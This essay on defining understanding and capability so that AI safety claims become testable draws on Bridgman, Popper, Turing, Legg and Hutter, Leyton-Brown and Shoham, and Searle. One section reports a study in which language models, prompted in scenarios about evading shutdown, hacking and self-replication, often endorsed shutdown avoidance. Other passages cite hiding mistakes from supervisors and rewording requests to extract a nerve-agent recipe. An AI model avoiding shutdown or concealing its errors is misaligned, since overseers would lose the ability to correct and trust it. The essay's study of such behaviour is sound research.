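# Defining understanding and capability in AI safety claims so that the claims can be tested

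## What a definition does to a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement about what an AI system can, cannot or would do, offered as a reason to fear the system or to trust it. Such claims rely on a few ordinary words, as when someone says that a model "understands" chemistry, is "capable" of breaking into a network, or cannot really "plan". Nobody can check the claims until somebody defines the words, and AI researchers mostly define them by results. In *Machine understanding* (2026), a review that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues observe that researchers typically measure a system's understanding by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. They add that it is often unclear whether the score constitutes understanding or is only a sign of it.

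That unclarity matters because a definition can turn a claim that might be false into one that could not be, without altering a word of it. Safety claims come in three kinds, and the trouble can arise in all of them:

- *This system can do X.* For example: this model can find and exploit a security flaw in a program it has never seen.
- *This system cannot do X.* For example: this model cannot give someone without laboratory training a working recipe for a nerve agent.
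- *A future system of kind K would do Y.* For example: a system that could run a company without human help would hide its mistakes from its supervisors.

Whether these are the plain statements of fact they appear to be depends on a few of their words. A system that leaves an error out of its weekly summary has omitted the error, but whether it has *hidden* the error depends partly on the system and partly on what "hide" means.

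### Bridgman's rule

An operational definition defines a term by the procedure for deciding whether it applies. For example, a hospital might define a fever as a reading above 38 °C on a thermometer under the tongue. In arguments about AI, the procedure is usually a test, and the definition is usually output-only, meaning that it covers what a system produces in response to inputs but not how the system produces it.

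The approach grew out of a practical problem in a physics laboratory. At Harvard, Percy Williams Bridgman studied how materials behave under very high pressure, work that won him a Nobel Prize in 1946. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and at those pressures every known gauge broke down. He had to devise one new measure after another, and each time it was unclear what made the new device a measure of *pressure*, since no older gauge still worked for comparison.

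Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, drew a general rule about concepts from this sort of difficulty. We know what length is, he argued, if we can tell the length of any object, and to do that we have to carry out certain operations, such as laying a rod end over end along a wall and counting. The concept of length is "synonymous" with those operations. He modeled this rule on Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Physicists before Einstein assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein asked what an observer would have to do to find out, and the answer turned out to depend on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought that anyone who had asked this question earlier would at least have allowed for that possibility.

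Applying the rule strictly multiplies concepts. To measure a large piece of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points through a theodolite (an instrument for measuring angles), and calculates the other distances on the assumption that light travels in straight lines. Bridgman considered this "optical" length a different concept from the "tactual" length measured with a rod, and strictly it should have had its own name. Physicists find the distance between planes of atoms in a crystal by solving an equation from the wave theory of light with data from X-ray experiments. People still call all of these "length" because the procedures give the same numbers wherever more than one can be used. Bridgman accepted that as a practical reason for keeping one word, but not as proof that the procedures measure one thing, and he warned that better instruments might some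 day show that the numbers differ.

The same reasoning applies to AI tests. Suppose one examiner gives a model a multiple-choice biology test and another asks it to design an experiment. Under Bridgman's rule, "understands biology" has two meanings, one for each test. If the two scores rise and fall together across today's models, the examiners have a fairly good reason to use the same phrase for both, but the pattern may not hold for the next model.

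Claims about future systems are the least able to satisfy the rule. Bridgman held that a physical concept has no definition in regions that experiment has not reached, and that any statement about such a region is "a conventionalised extrapolation", which only later experiments can justify. He expected people to keep making such statements, but asked them to stay aware of how loose the statements are. The claim "a system of kind K would do Y" is an extrapolation of this sort when nobody has built a K. If "understands" means a certain score on tests written for current models, then someone who applies the word to a machine ten years off has either extended the definition without saying so or is using the word without one.

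Few philosophers now defend the rule in its strict form. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992), a history of the idea's career in psychology, recounts an objection L. J. Russell made in 1928. When a rod and a theodolite give the same length, the agreement means something to the people who use them. If rod length and surveyor's length were just two separate concepts, it would mean no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across the same person's chest both reading 37. Bridgman also retreated, admitting in 1938 that equating meaning with operations was, out of context, going too far. Later psychologists kept operational definitions as a provisional way to state which signs they would go by.

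Another objection applies directly to tests of AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Gillies with pointing out that if a method of measurement entirely defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, and it is pointless to ask whether it is. For example, a thermometer cannot give a wrong temperature if "temperature" means whatever that thermometer reads.

### What a claim rules out

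Karl Popper's account of falsifiability helps describe what is missing in a case like the thermometer's. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper wanted to distinguish empirical science from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. He proposed that experience must be able to refute a scientific statement. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this criterion because a dry day would contradict it, but no weather could contradict "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow." A claim is therefore falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, even if the claim is true and nobody expects to make that observation.

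Popper makes this more exact in a later chapter of the book, *Falsifiability*. He considers all the statements, true or false, that could report a particular occurrence. A theory contradicts some of these reports, which he calls its potential falsifiers, and permits the rest. The theory is falsifiable if it has any potential falsifiers. It implies that they are false, and implies nothing about whether the reports it permits are true. The testable content of a claim is the set of possible observations that the claim rules out. Popper wrote of laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". For example, "it will rain here tomorrow before noon" has more testable content than "it will rain here tomorrow" because it rules out more.

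Supporting cases do not make a claim testable, however many there are. Popper gave the example of astrology, which draws on a vast stock of observations from horoscopes and biographies but still does not meet scientific standards. He never said that unfalsifiable statements are meaningless, and he complained in a footnote about critics who thought he had. Bridgman was harsher and called absolute time meaningless because no operation measures it. An unfalsifiable safety claim can express a reasonable worry, but since no test result can count against it, good test results cannot do much to support it.

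The three kinds of safety claim can be refuted in different ways. A single reproducible success refutes "This model cannot do X", but no number of failures proves it. A single success establishes "This model can do X", but if the claim means only that there is *some* way of getting X out of the model, no number of failures refutes it, because an untried method might work. Popper made this point about bare statements that something exists, which have no potential falsifiers. To be refutable, the claim has to specify the conditions under which the model would do X. "A future system of kind K would do Y" can't be tested today because no K exists yet, but it is still falsifiable, because a K that failed to do Y would contradict it. It becomes unfalsifiable if its author counts a system as a K only if it does Y.

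This last claim is true by definition. It follows from the meanings of its words, so it rules out no observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) contrasts "Pediatricians are doctors" with "Pediatricians are rich". Anyone who knows the words knows that the first is true, but the truth of the second depends on how much money pediatricians have. W. V. O. Quine rejected the distinction between these two kinds of sentence, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* records. His rejection is a reason to think that real sentences may not divide neatly, but the clear cases are enough here.

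The same sentence can be true by definition or open to refutation by experiment, depending on how it is read. In a footnote to *Falsifiability*, Popper discusses the statement that lead melts at about 335 °C. He attributes to Cornelius the view that this melting point is part of what "lead" means. Nothing could then refute the statement, because a metal that melted at 400 °C would not be lead, even if it resembled lead in every other way. Popper himself took the statement to mean that the element with atomic number 82 always melts at about 335 °C, whatever anyone calls it, and an experiment could contradict that.

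He also saw that people can save a threatened theory by changing a definition after the fact. He allowed such changes only if everyone then treated the result as a new theory and tested it afresh. If someone says that a model cannot plan, watches it plan, and then says that real planning requires something more, they have replaced their original claim with a new one, which may be true but needs its own tests.

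"Understands" works the same way as "lead". Suppose a hospital is considering using a model to check prescriptions, and the supplier claims that any model that scores at least 90% on its test understands drug interactions. If the supplier defines "understands drug interactions" as scoring at least 90% on that test, the claim means only that any model that scores at least 90% scores at least 90%. It would still be true if a model passed the test and then missed every dangerous pair of drugs on the wards. But if "understands" means flagging at least 95 in every 100 dangerous pairs, including pairs that aren't on the test, then a model that scores 92% on the test and catches half of the new pairs refutes the claim.

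The definition that makes the supplier's sentence empty does not make every claim that uses "understands" empty. Under that definition, "This model understands drug interactions" could still be false, because the model might score 70%. The definition that gives the hospital something to check also refers only to outputs, but it covers more of them than the test does.

### Constitutes, or is evidence for

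The supplier's two definitions differ in how passing a test relates to understanding. Passing *constitutes* understanding if understanding is nothing more than passing, and it is *evidence for* understanding if understanding is something further that passing indicates.

Psychologists have faced this ambiguity for a century. Green describes how students learn to study anger. They cannot measure it directly, so they measure loudness of voice or blood pressure and call that the operational definition. He thinks most psychologists take the loud voice to be a symptom of a real state. A strict behaviourist might say that anger is just the loud voice and the rest of the display. Edwin Boring came close to the strict position in 1923 when he said that "intelligence is what the tests test".

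Which criticisms of a test make sense depends on whether its result is treated as evidence of a property or as the definition of that property. In the 1930s Edward Tolman, a psychologist who worked with rats, defined a rat's demand for food by depriving it of food for a set number of hours and counting how often it would cross an electrified grid to eat. Green objects that the count mixes the rat's need for food with its tolerance for electric shock. This objection makes sense only if the crossings are evidence of hunger. If they define the demand for food, then a rat that minds shocks less wants food more, by definition. Similarly, someone who objects that a language model may have passed a safety test because it recognised the questions must assume that passing is evidence of safety, not its definition.

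Chen and colleagues bring the distinction to AI with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One of them, LOOK-UP, is a look-up table, a store of ready-made answers with one for each expected input. It holds past observations for one second, two seconds and so on. The other, EQUATION, calculates the distance *d* from the time *t* and the acceleration due to gravity *g*:

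*d* = ½ *g* *t*²

The formula ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than the table for times the table includes. On the same assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%. Two scientists accept these facts but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. "Dr Benchmark" picks LOOK-UP because he holds that performance at least partly constitutes understanding. "Dr Decode" holds that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its inner structure captures something about how falling works. Chen and colleagues do not take a side, since the answer depends on what one takes understanding to be.

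More data from the same assessment would not settle the disagreement, because the scientists already accept the scores, but a different input might show why it matters. For a fall of two and a half seconds, EQUATION gives a distance of about 31 metres, while a table with entries only for whole seconds gives no answer. Dr Decode could say that this difference was predictable from how the two systems work inside. Dr Benchmark could say that the result is one more output, which a better benchmark would have included. Both replies are reasonable, and people deciding whether to trust a system outside its test conditions need to know which to rely on.

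Defining understanding or capability by outputs is attractive because people can observe outputs, and a harmful output does harm whatever happened inside the system. The worry, which the philosopher John Searle pressed against his opponents, is that people can make any claim about a machine's mind true by redefining its words. Both points bear on whether safety claims can still be wrong if people define understanding or capability by outputs alone.

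## The case for defining understanding by outputs

The best-known case for judging machines by their outputs comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" but did not define "think". He wrote that relying on the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would turn the question into an opinion poll, which he called absurd. Instead, he replaced the question with one that people could settle by playing a game.

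In the game, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Typing hides the players' voices and appearance, and the messages can cover almost any subject. His sample exchange moves from a sonnet about the Forth Bridge to a sum and then a chess problem. The answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100, but this doesn't show that the player is a machine, because people also get sums wrong.

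Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator in the imitation game would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This prediction could turn out to be false, whereas he called the original question, "Can machines think?", "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He did not think that failing the game would prove much, because a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and give itself away.

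It is less clear whether Turing took passing the test to constitute thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people also use the phrase "the Turing Test" for purely behavioural conditions that supposedly guarantee, logically, the presence of a mind. But in a 1952 discussion quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing said he did not see "that we need to agree on a definition at all". The philosopher James Moor defends the test as a source of inductive evidence, not as an operational definition. In his view, a pass is good evidence of intelligence, but poor performances in later games could outweigh it.

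*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) illustrates why the stronger reading appeals to people. A boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold, because a cold is caused by a germ that he may not have. But if Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it is silly to say that he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship, because talking like that is fluency. If understanding is like fluency, a definition based only on outputs leaves nothing out.

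### From conversation to any environment

A conversation test favours whatever talks like a person. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would also work for a dog or a robot. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, however it works inside. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with a new observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. For example, in one game the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

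Their formal measure adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, capped at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that tries actions and remembers which ones led to reward scores higher, because it earns some reward in a great many environments.

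Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". They treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as planning and reasoning, whatever those abilities turn out to be, and would accept even a gigantic look-up table if it performed well enough. They care about understanding only if it measurably affects performance, and they argue that if it does, their intelligence measure, Υ, already partly measures it.

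The definition is still under discussion. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) examines it as one of several candidates. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects giving simple environments extra weight. A different set of weights could rank the same agents differently. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Any practical test has to estimate Υ from a sample of environments, so its score can differ from Υ.

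### A scope, a grade and a ban on the ridiculous

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) take the same approach to understanding, which they aim to define as well as assess. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held in 1878 that our idea of a thing is nothing more than our idea of its practical effects, so two concepts with the same practical consequences are one concept. On this view, looking inside a system for what understanding "actually is" reveals nothing useful beyond how well the system answers questions.

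Nobody simply understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism, so the definition starts with a scope. Formally, a domain has four parts:

- *Q*, a set of questions;
- *Δ*, a probability distribution over *Q*, which gives the chance that each question comes up;
- *A*, a set of possible answers, which includes "I don't know";
- *S*, a rule that gives each answer to each question a score from 0 to 1.

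An answer that scores 0 is called *ridiculous*. "I don't know" can receive any score, depending on the question. It is a terrible reply to "What is 1 + 1?" but an excellent one when the question is whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. The scope should also include natural rewordings of its questions, so that a system can't pass by fitting one wording.

Two thresholds complete the definition. The passing grade, *PG*, is fairly high, for example 0.7. The limit on ridiculous answers, *RID*, is very low, for example 0.001. A system understands the scope if and only if, for questions drawn from *Δ*:

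- its average score is at least *PG*; and
- its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is at most *RID*.

The definition needs the second condition because a model can have a high average score and still give disastrous answers. A model that checks prescriptions for a hospital could score 0.95 on 98 questions out of 100, approve a fatal combination of drugs on the other two, and still average 0.93. Leyton-Brown and Shoham do not set the limit on ridiculous answers at zero, partly because people who understand a subject have occasional lapses, and partly because no finite test can distinguish "never" from "almost never". They suggest choosing the limit by deciding how many sensible answers in a row to require. For a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, the limit has to be about 1 in 2,000.

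They concluded that the language models of the time understood no nontrivial domain. They had 2023 systems in mind, so this is little evidence about current ones, but it shows that a system can fail to meet a definition of understanding based on outputs.

### Three hundred clean answers

To apply the definition with certainty, an examiner would have to ask every question in the scope, which is infeasible for any scope of interest. Leyton-Brown and Shoham draw questions at random instead. Shieber compares this kind of sampling to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. The share of darts that land in the patch gives an estimate of how much of the board is red, and the estimate improves with more darts.

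Suppose a system gives ridiculous answers at an unknown rate *r*. The chance that it answers *n* independent questions without giving one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *r* were 1%, the chance of no ridiculous answers to 300 questions would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. An examiner who sees none in 300 answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, when none of *n* answers is ridiculous, the 95% upper bound on *r* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.

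| Random questions, no ridiculous answer | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Lowering the upper bound on the rate of ridiculous answers by a factor of ten takes ten times as many questions. If the hospital checks 1,000 prescriptions a day, a rate of 1% means ten ridiculous answers a day, and a test of 300 questions with no ridiculous answers cannot rule out a rate just below 1%. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the hospital would see one ridiculous answer about every ten days.

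Three ridiculous answers in 10,000 raise the upper bound on their rate from 0.03% to 0.09%, which is over the limit of 1 in 2,000. The procedure can also end without a verdict. One ridiculous answer in 100 questions is too little evidence to fail a system under that limit, but ten in 1,000 are enough. Average scores need less data. If a system averages 0.9 over 100 random questions, its true average is above 0.81 with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers.

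At $10 per human judgement, marking 10,000 answers costs $100,000 and marking 30,000 costs $300,000. The examiners have to pay again whenever somebody retrains the model or changes the questions.

### Where the questions come from

The calculation works for a scope of any size and any distribution of questions, but each question must be drawn independently from the distribution that the claim is about. This requirement is hard to meet. If the supplier of the prescription checker picks 300 cases from a textbook, the bound applies at best to textbook cases. If the supplier writes ten questions and rewords each thirty times, it has far fewer than 300 independent draws.

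People who write tests also leave out questions that seem too obvious to ask. Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention the worry that a system might answer sophisticated questions well but fail the obvious ones. They are not sure how serious this is, since a system without the background knowledge would probably get some hard questions wrong eventually. Choosing test questions at random from real use would partly address the problem, because real users do ask obvious questions.

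Randomly sampled questions are a poor model of how someone would try to misuse a system. A person who wants a recipe for a nerve agent will reword a request until something works, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 over ordinary questions is little reassurance. Turing's interrogator is more like that person, because he can choose each question based on the last answer. Questioning a system this way is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

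### What an explanation is worth

Teachers can ask fewer questions if they have pupils explain their answers. If a pupil shows a correct method for long multiplication, the teacher has less need to set many more problems. Leyton-Brown and Shoham include explanations in their test, but an explanation counts only if it is an unambiguous procedure that would also answer other questions, such as a piece of code, an equation or a particular table to consult. It isn't enough for an explanation to sound plausible. They reproduce a conversation from November 2023 in which ChatGPT got a puzzle about the order of three events wrong and gave convincing but bogus reasons.

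Suppose that a procedure covers a share *p* of the questions and never gives a ridiculous answer to them. Any remaining doubt concerns the other questions, and the examiner can draw the whole sample from those. The bound for the full scope is then

(1 − *p*) × (the bound for the questions that the procedure does not cover)

In one example, half the scope is multiplication and half is literature, and the system supplies its procedure for multiplication. Each literature question then counts as about two ordinary questions for bounding the rate of ridiculous answers, and as four for estimating the average score. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 would take about 15,000 answers, none of them ridiculous, instead of 30,000.

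Asking a system for its procedure lets an examiner ask fewer test questions only under two assumptions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge are substantial. The system must have used the procedure it gave, and it must use that procedure reliably on every question the procedure covers. Both assumptions are about how the system produces its answers, which the definition was supposed to leave out. An examiner could check them by asking more multiplication questions, but asking for the procedure was meant to make those questions unnecessary. If the system writes code and an ordinary computer runs it, anyone can see that the code produced that answer, but not whether the system will write the same code next time.

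### Capability under a stated protocol

Safety researchers also define capability by outputs, in at least one case explicitly to avoid claims that are true by definition. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) examines the fear that people will lose the ability to steer AI systems as the systems become more capable. Part of the fear comes from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate strategies, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal.

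Hoscilowicz avoids the word "intelligence" because it has no agreed definition and may carry over assumptions from biology that "lead to tautological conclusions". For example, if being intelligent includes having a will of one's own, then more intelligent systems are harder to steer by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. He defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and steerability as how effectively an intervention changes its behaviour. Under these definitions, a system could turn out to be both very capable and easy to steer, so the fear that more capable systems will be harder to steer could be mistaken.

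Hoscilowicz's experiment used 76 written scenarios on themes such as evading shutdown, hacking and self-replication, and six versions of the language model Qwen3. He ended each prompt with either a short text that encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act or one that demanded transparency and compliance with human overrides. A second model, GPT-5.2, labelled the responses. For the larger instruction-tuned version, the share of responses that proposed or endorsed strategies such as avoiding shutdown was 81.69% with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. The smaller instruction-tuned version's share was 4.23% with the second ending, so the larger version was at least no harder to restrain. The difference between the two versions is about one scenario, and he warns against reading anything into gaps of a few percentage points.

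He also uses "shutdown avoidance" to mean a group of outputs under a scoring rule, and draws no conclusion about what the model intends. This makes his claims testable but narrow. They cover what six models wrote in one response per prompt, and a model that controls a real server might act differently. He ranked the models' capability roughly, by size and type, so the results are only a weak test of what happens as capability grows. Because people wrote the scenarios by hand, the arithmetic for randomly sampled questions does not apply, and even if it did, 76 clean responses would only put an upper bound of 3.9% on the rate.

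### Agreement, harm and prediction

One argument for defining understanding by outputs is that observers can agree on the result. People who disagree about whether a machine thinks can still count how often an interrogator guesses wrong. Leyton-Brown and Shoham complain that when one person insists that understanding requires a "world model" and another denies it, neither has anything more to offer. Their own framework still relies on judgement, because somebody has to choose the scope and decide which answers are ridiculous. But examiners can write those choices down before the test, and others can dispute them. Observers can still agree on a wrong result if the test is faulty.

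A second argument is that harm comes from what systems do. Legg and Hutter write that in practice what matters is "how well something works". If a prescription checker approves a fatal dose, the patient is no better off if the model understood pharmacology. This clearly supports making safety claims *about* outputs, but it is a weaker reason for basing them only on outputs that people have already seen, because a hospital wants to prevent harm from answers the model has yet to give.

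The argument from prediction deals with those answers. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter described intelligence as the ability to deal with a range of possibilities that "cannot be wholly anticipated". A definition with a wide scope covers such possibilities. If "this model understands drug interactions" means that it meets both of Leyton-Brown and Shoham's conditions over all the prescriptions the hospital might see, the claim yields many testable predictions, many of them about prescriptions that nobody has tried.

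The test can also give the wrong result, because understanding here means performance over the whole scope, and performance on the sample is only evidence of it. If a model gave 300 error-free answers by luck and then made serious errors on 3% of new prescriptions, those errors would refute the claim, and nobody would need to examine the model's internals to discover them.

All of this depends on the scope being larger than the sample. If the scope is only the 300 questions on the supplier's own test, there are no unseen answers to predict, and the claim only reports a score.

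A claim with a wide scope needs a test sample drawn from the whole scope. Legg and Hutter describe a program made up only of routines for standard IQ questions, such as number sequences and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. People's IQ scores do predict how well they do in school and in other demanding work, but using the tests this way assumes that the test-taker is not such a program. The program fairly passes a test whose scope is IQ questions, but those questions are not a random sample of demanding mental work in general, so its score supports no bound on its performance across that wider scope.

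The hospital can draw at random from last year's prescriptions, and the bound also holds for next year's if they are much the same. It may not hold if doctors start prescribing a drug that did not exist last year. The definition can cover the new drug, but the hospital would need some reason besides last year's sample to expect the model to handle it well.

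## Searle's objection that redefinition trivialises a claim

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could give all the right answers and still understand nothing. His example was a man who answers questions in Chinese without knowing the language. The paper makes at least three arguments against judging minds by their outputs, though people often treat them as one. Searle argues that two systems can pass the same test though only one of them understands, that some ways of ascribing minds would also ascribe them to thermostats and stomachs, and that redefining a claim's terms can make the claim trivial. An answer to one of these arguments may not answer the others. Only the third mentions testability, and it covers less than people tend to assume.

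Searle objected to a thesis he named strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about stories set in restaurants. Suppose a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program would print "no", as a person would, though the story doesn't say.

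### The man in the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him two more batches, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the first batch holds background knowledge, the second is a story and the third is a list of questions about it. The people outside call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. In time the rules and his skill at following them become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but Searle thinks it obvious that he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

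Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because the man in the room runs the program without understanding Chinese, and a computer running it would have nothing that he lacks. Searle expected critics to say that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, and said that he understood French stories less well than English ones, and German stories less well still. But he needed only clear cases, and he took his understanding of Chinese to be zero.

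Searle claims that no set of rules is enough for understanding, because a person could follow any of them without understanding. He warned against a weaker reading of the story, on which it shows only that two machines can match inputs to outputs by different rules. Ned Block's look-up machine, an imaginary device with a stored reply for every conversation, is closer to an illustration of that weaker point. Because Searle's claim covers every set of rules, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* treats the room as an attempted counterexample to both behaviourism, which holds that acting as if one understands is enough, and functionalism, which requires the right procedure to produce the behaviour. An output-only definition of understanding is a version of behaviourism, so the room would still count against it even if Searle were wrong about functionalism.

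### Two systems that pass one test

Searle concludes from the story that two systems could both pass Turing's test although only one of them understands. If passing constituted understanding, anything that passed would understand, so one system that passes without understanding is enough to refute the definition. The reasoning is valid, but it depends entirely on the premise that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

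The best-known reply, which Searle calls the systems reply, denies that premise. Its defenders hold that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The man now contains the whole system, but he still understands no Chinese. Some defenders then say that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and the adequacy of that test is the point in dispute.

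That last complaint is fair, but Searle's argument that the man could memorise the rules is weaker than he supposes. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford who helped found the field of AI, pointed out in a draft letter to *Scientific American* that computers routinely run one program inside another. For example, a program that contains nothing about chess can carry out the instructions of one that plays it. McCarthy (1989) called the man's usual personality Man1 and the process he carries out by following the rules Man2, and said that Man2 knows Chinese and Man1 doesn't. If this distinction makes sense, Man1's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that Man2 fails to understand it too.

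Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar point in *The Mind's I*, an anthology that reprinted Searle's paper with their critical commentary. Searle attacked the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, and complained that the editors had him dismissing the rest of the system as "a few slips of paper" when he had written "bits of paper". Dennett apologised for the misquotation in a letter to the magazine that June, but denied that their case depended on it. He suggested picturing a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff, which sounds more like something with powers that none of its parts has. He added that a person can enjoy a pizza, but it is futile to look for the part of the person that enjoys it. Denying that a system understands Chinese because none of its parts does is the same mistake in reverse.

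Searle answered in The New York Review of Books that he had never argued from the parts to the whole. He wrote that neither the man nor the whole system, however large, has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. Both have what he calls syntax (rules about shapes) but no semantics (meaning). This answer is consistent, but it may make his argument circular. In Searle's later writings, the statement that syntax is not sufficient for semantics appears as an axiom, and the room is usually taken as the reason to believe it. If the axiom is also needed to show that the whole room doesn't understand, a reader who doubts it at the start has little reason to accept it at the end.

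Searle's Chinese room is better evidence about what "understand" means than about whether the room understands Chinese. People who know every answer the room would give still disagree about whether it does, and both sides seem to grasp the question. This suggests that "understands", in ordinary use, doesn't simply mean "gives the right answers". That isn't a problem for someone who openly replaces the ordinary word with a more precise one, as Turing did when he replaced "Can machines think?" with a question about a game.

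### What behaviour is evidence of

Another reply is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves equally well, we should say that it understands too. Searle answered that the question is what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know that they have them. On this view, behaviour can be evidence for understanding without constituting it.

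This distinction counts against some of Searle's own conclusions. He considers a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its head, programmed to simulate every synapse of a human brain, whose behaviour nobody could tell from a person's. He agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would drop the idea if we learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. So Searle accepts behaviour as evidence, but thinks knowledge of the inner workings can outweigh it. Moor, by contrast, looked to further games for evidence that could outweigh a pass.

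Larry Hauser, a critic of the argument who wrote its Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, uses this to separate two claims that Searle calls strong AI: that computers really do think, and that thinking is nothing but computation. Even if the room refutes the second claim, computers might still think, and their behaviour is still some reason to believe that they do. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, sides with Searle on the main point but makes a similar criticism in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001). He writes that Searle thought he had invalidated the Turing test as an indicator of mental states, when everybody had always known that the test was fallible.

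A hospital can't use Searle's Chinese room argument to estimate how often a model will miss dangerous prescriptions. A version of the room built to check prescriptions would, by stipulation, answer as well as a good pharmacist. If Searle is right, the room doesn't understand pharmacology in his sense, but the hospital has no reason to expect it to make more mistakes than the pharmacist.

### Thermostats and stomachs

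Searle also argues that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. At some level of description, a stomach takes something in, processes it and puts something out, and it can be described as running any number of programs. If the right inputs and outputs with a program in between are enough for understanding, he doesn't see how to deny that stomachs, hearts and livers understand things. He rejects the objection that the room handles information while the stomach handles food, because the Chinese symbols are meaningless to the man in the room. Only people outside treat them as information, and they could treat the contents of a stomach the same way.

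Searle found an example of the same looseness in the AI literature. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) wrote that "Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle makes two objections without separating them. The first is that the claim is false. He says the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that contradicts them is mistaken. He admits that he is asserting this without argument. The second is that if thermostats have beliefs, then "the mind is everywhere", and the theory can't explain what distinguishes minds from livers, which is what we wanted to know.

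The complaint that the mind would be everywhere is more relevant here, because a claim can't be tested if everything meets its criterion. If every object counts as understanding something, saying that a model understands something doesn't rule out anything about the model.

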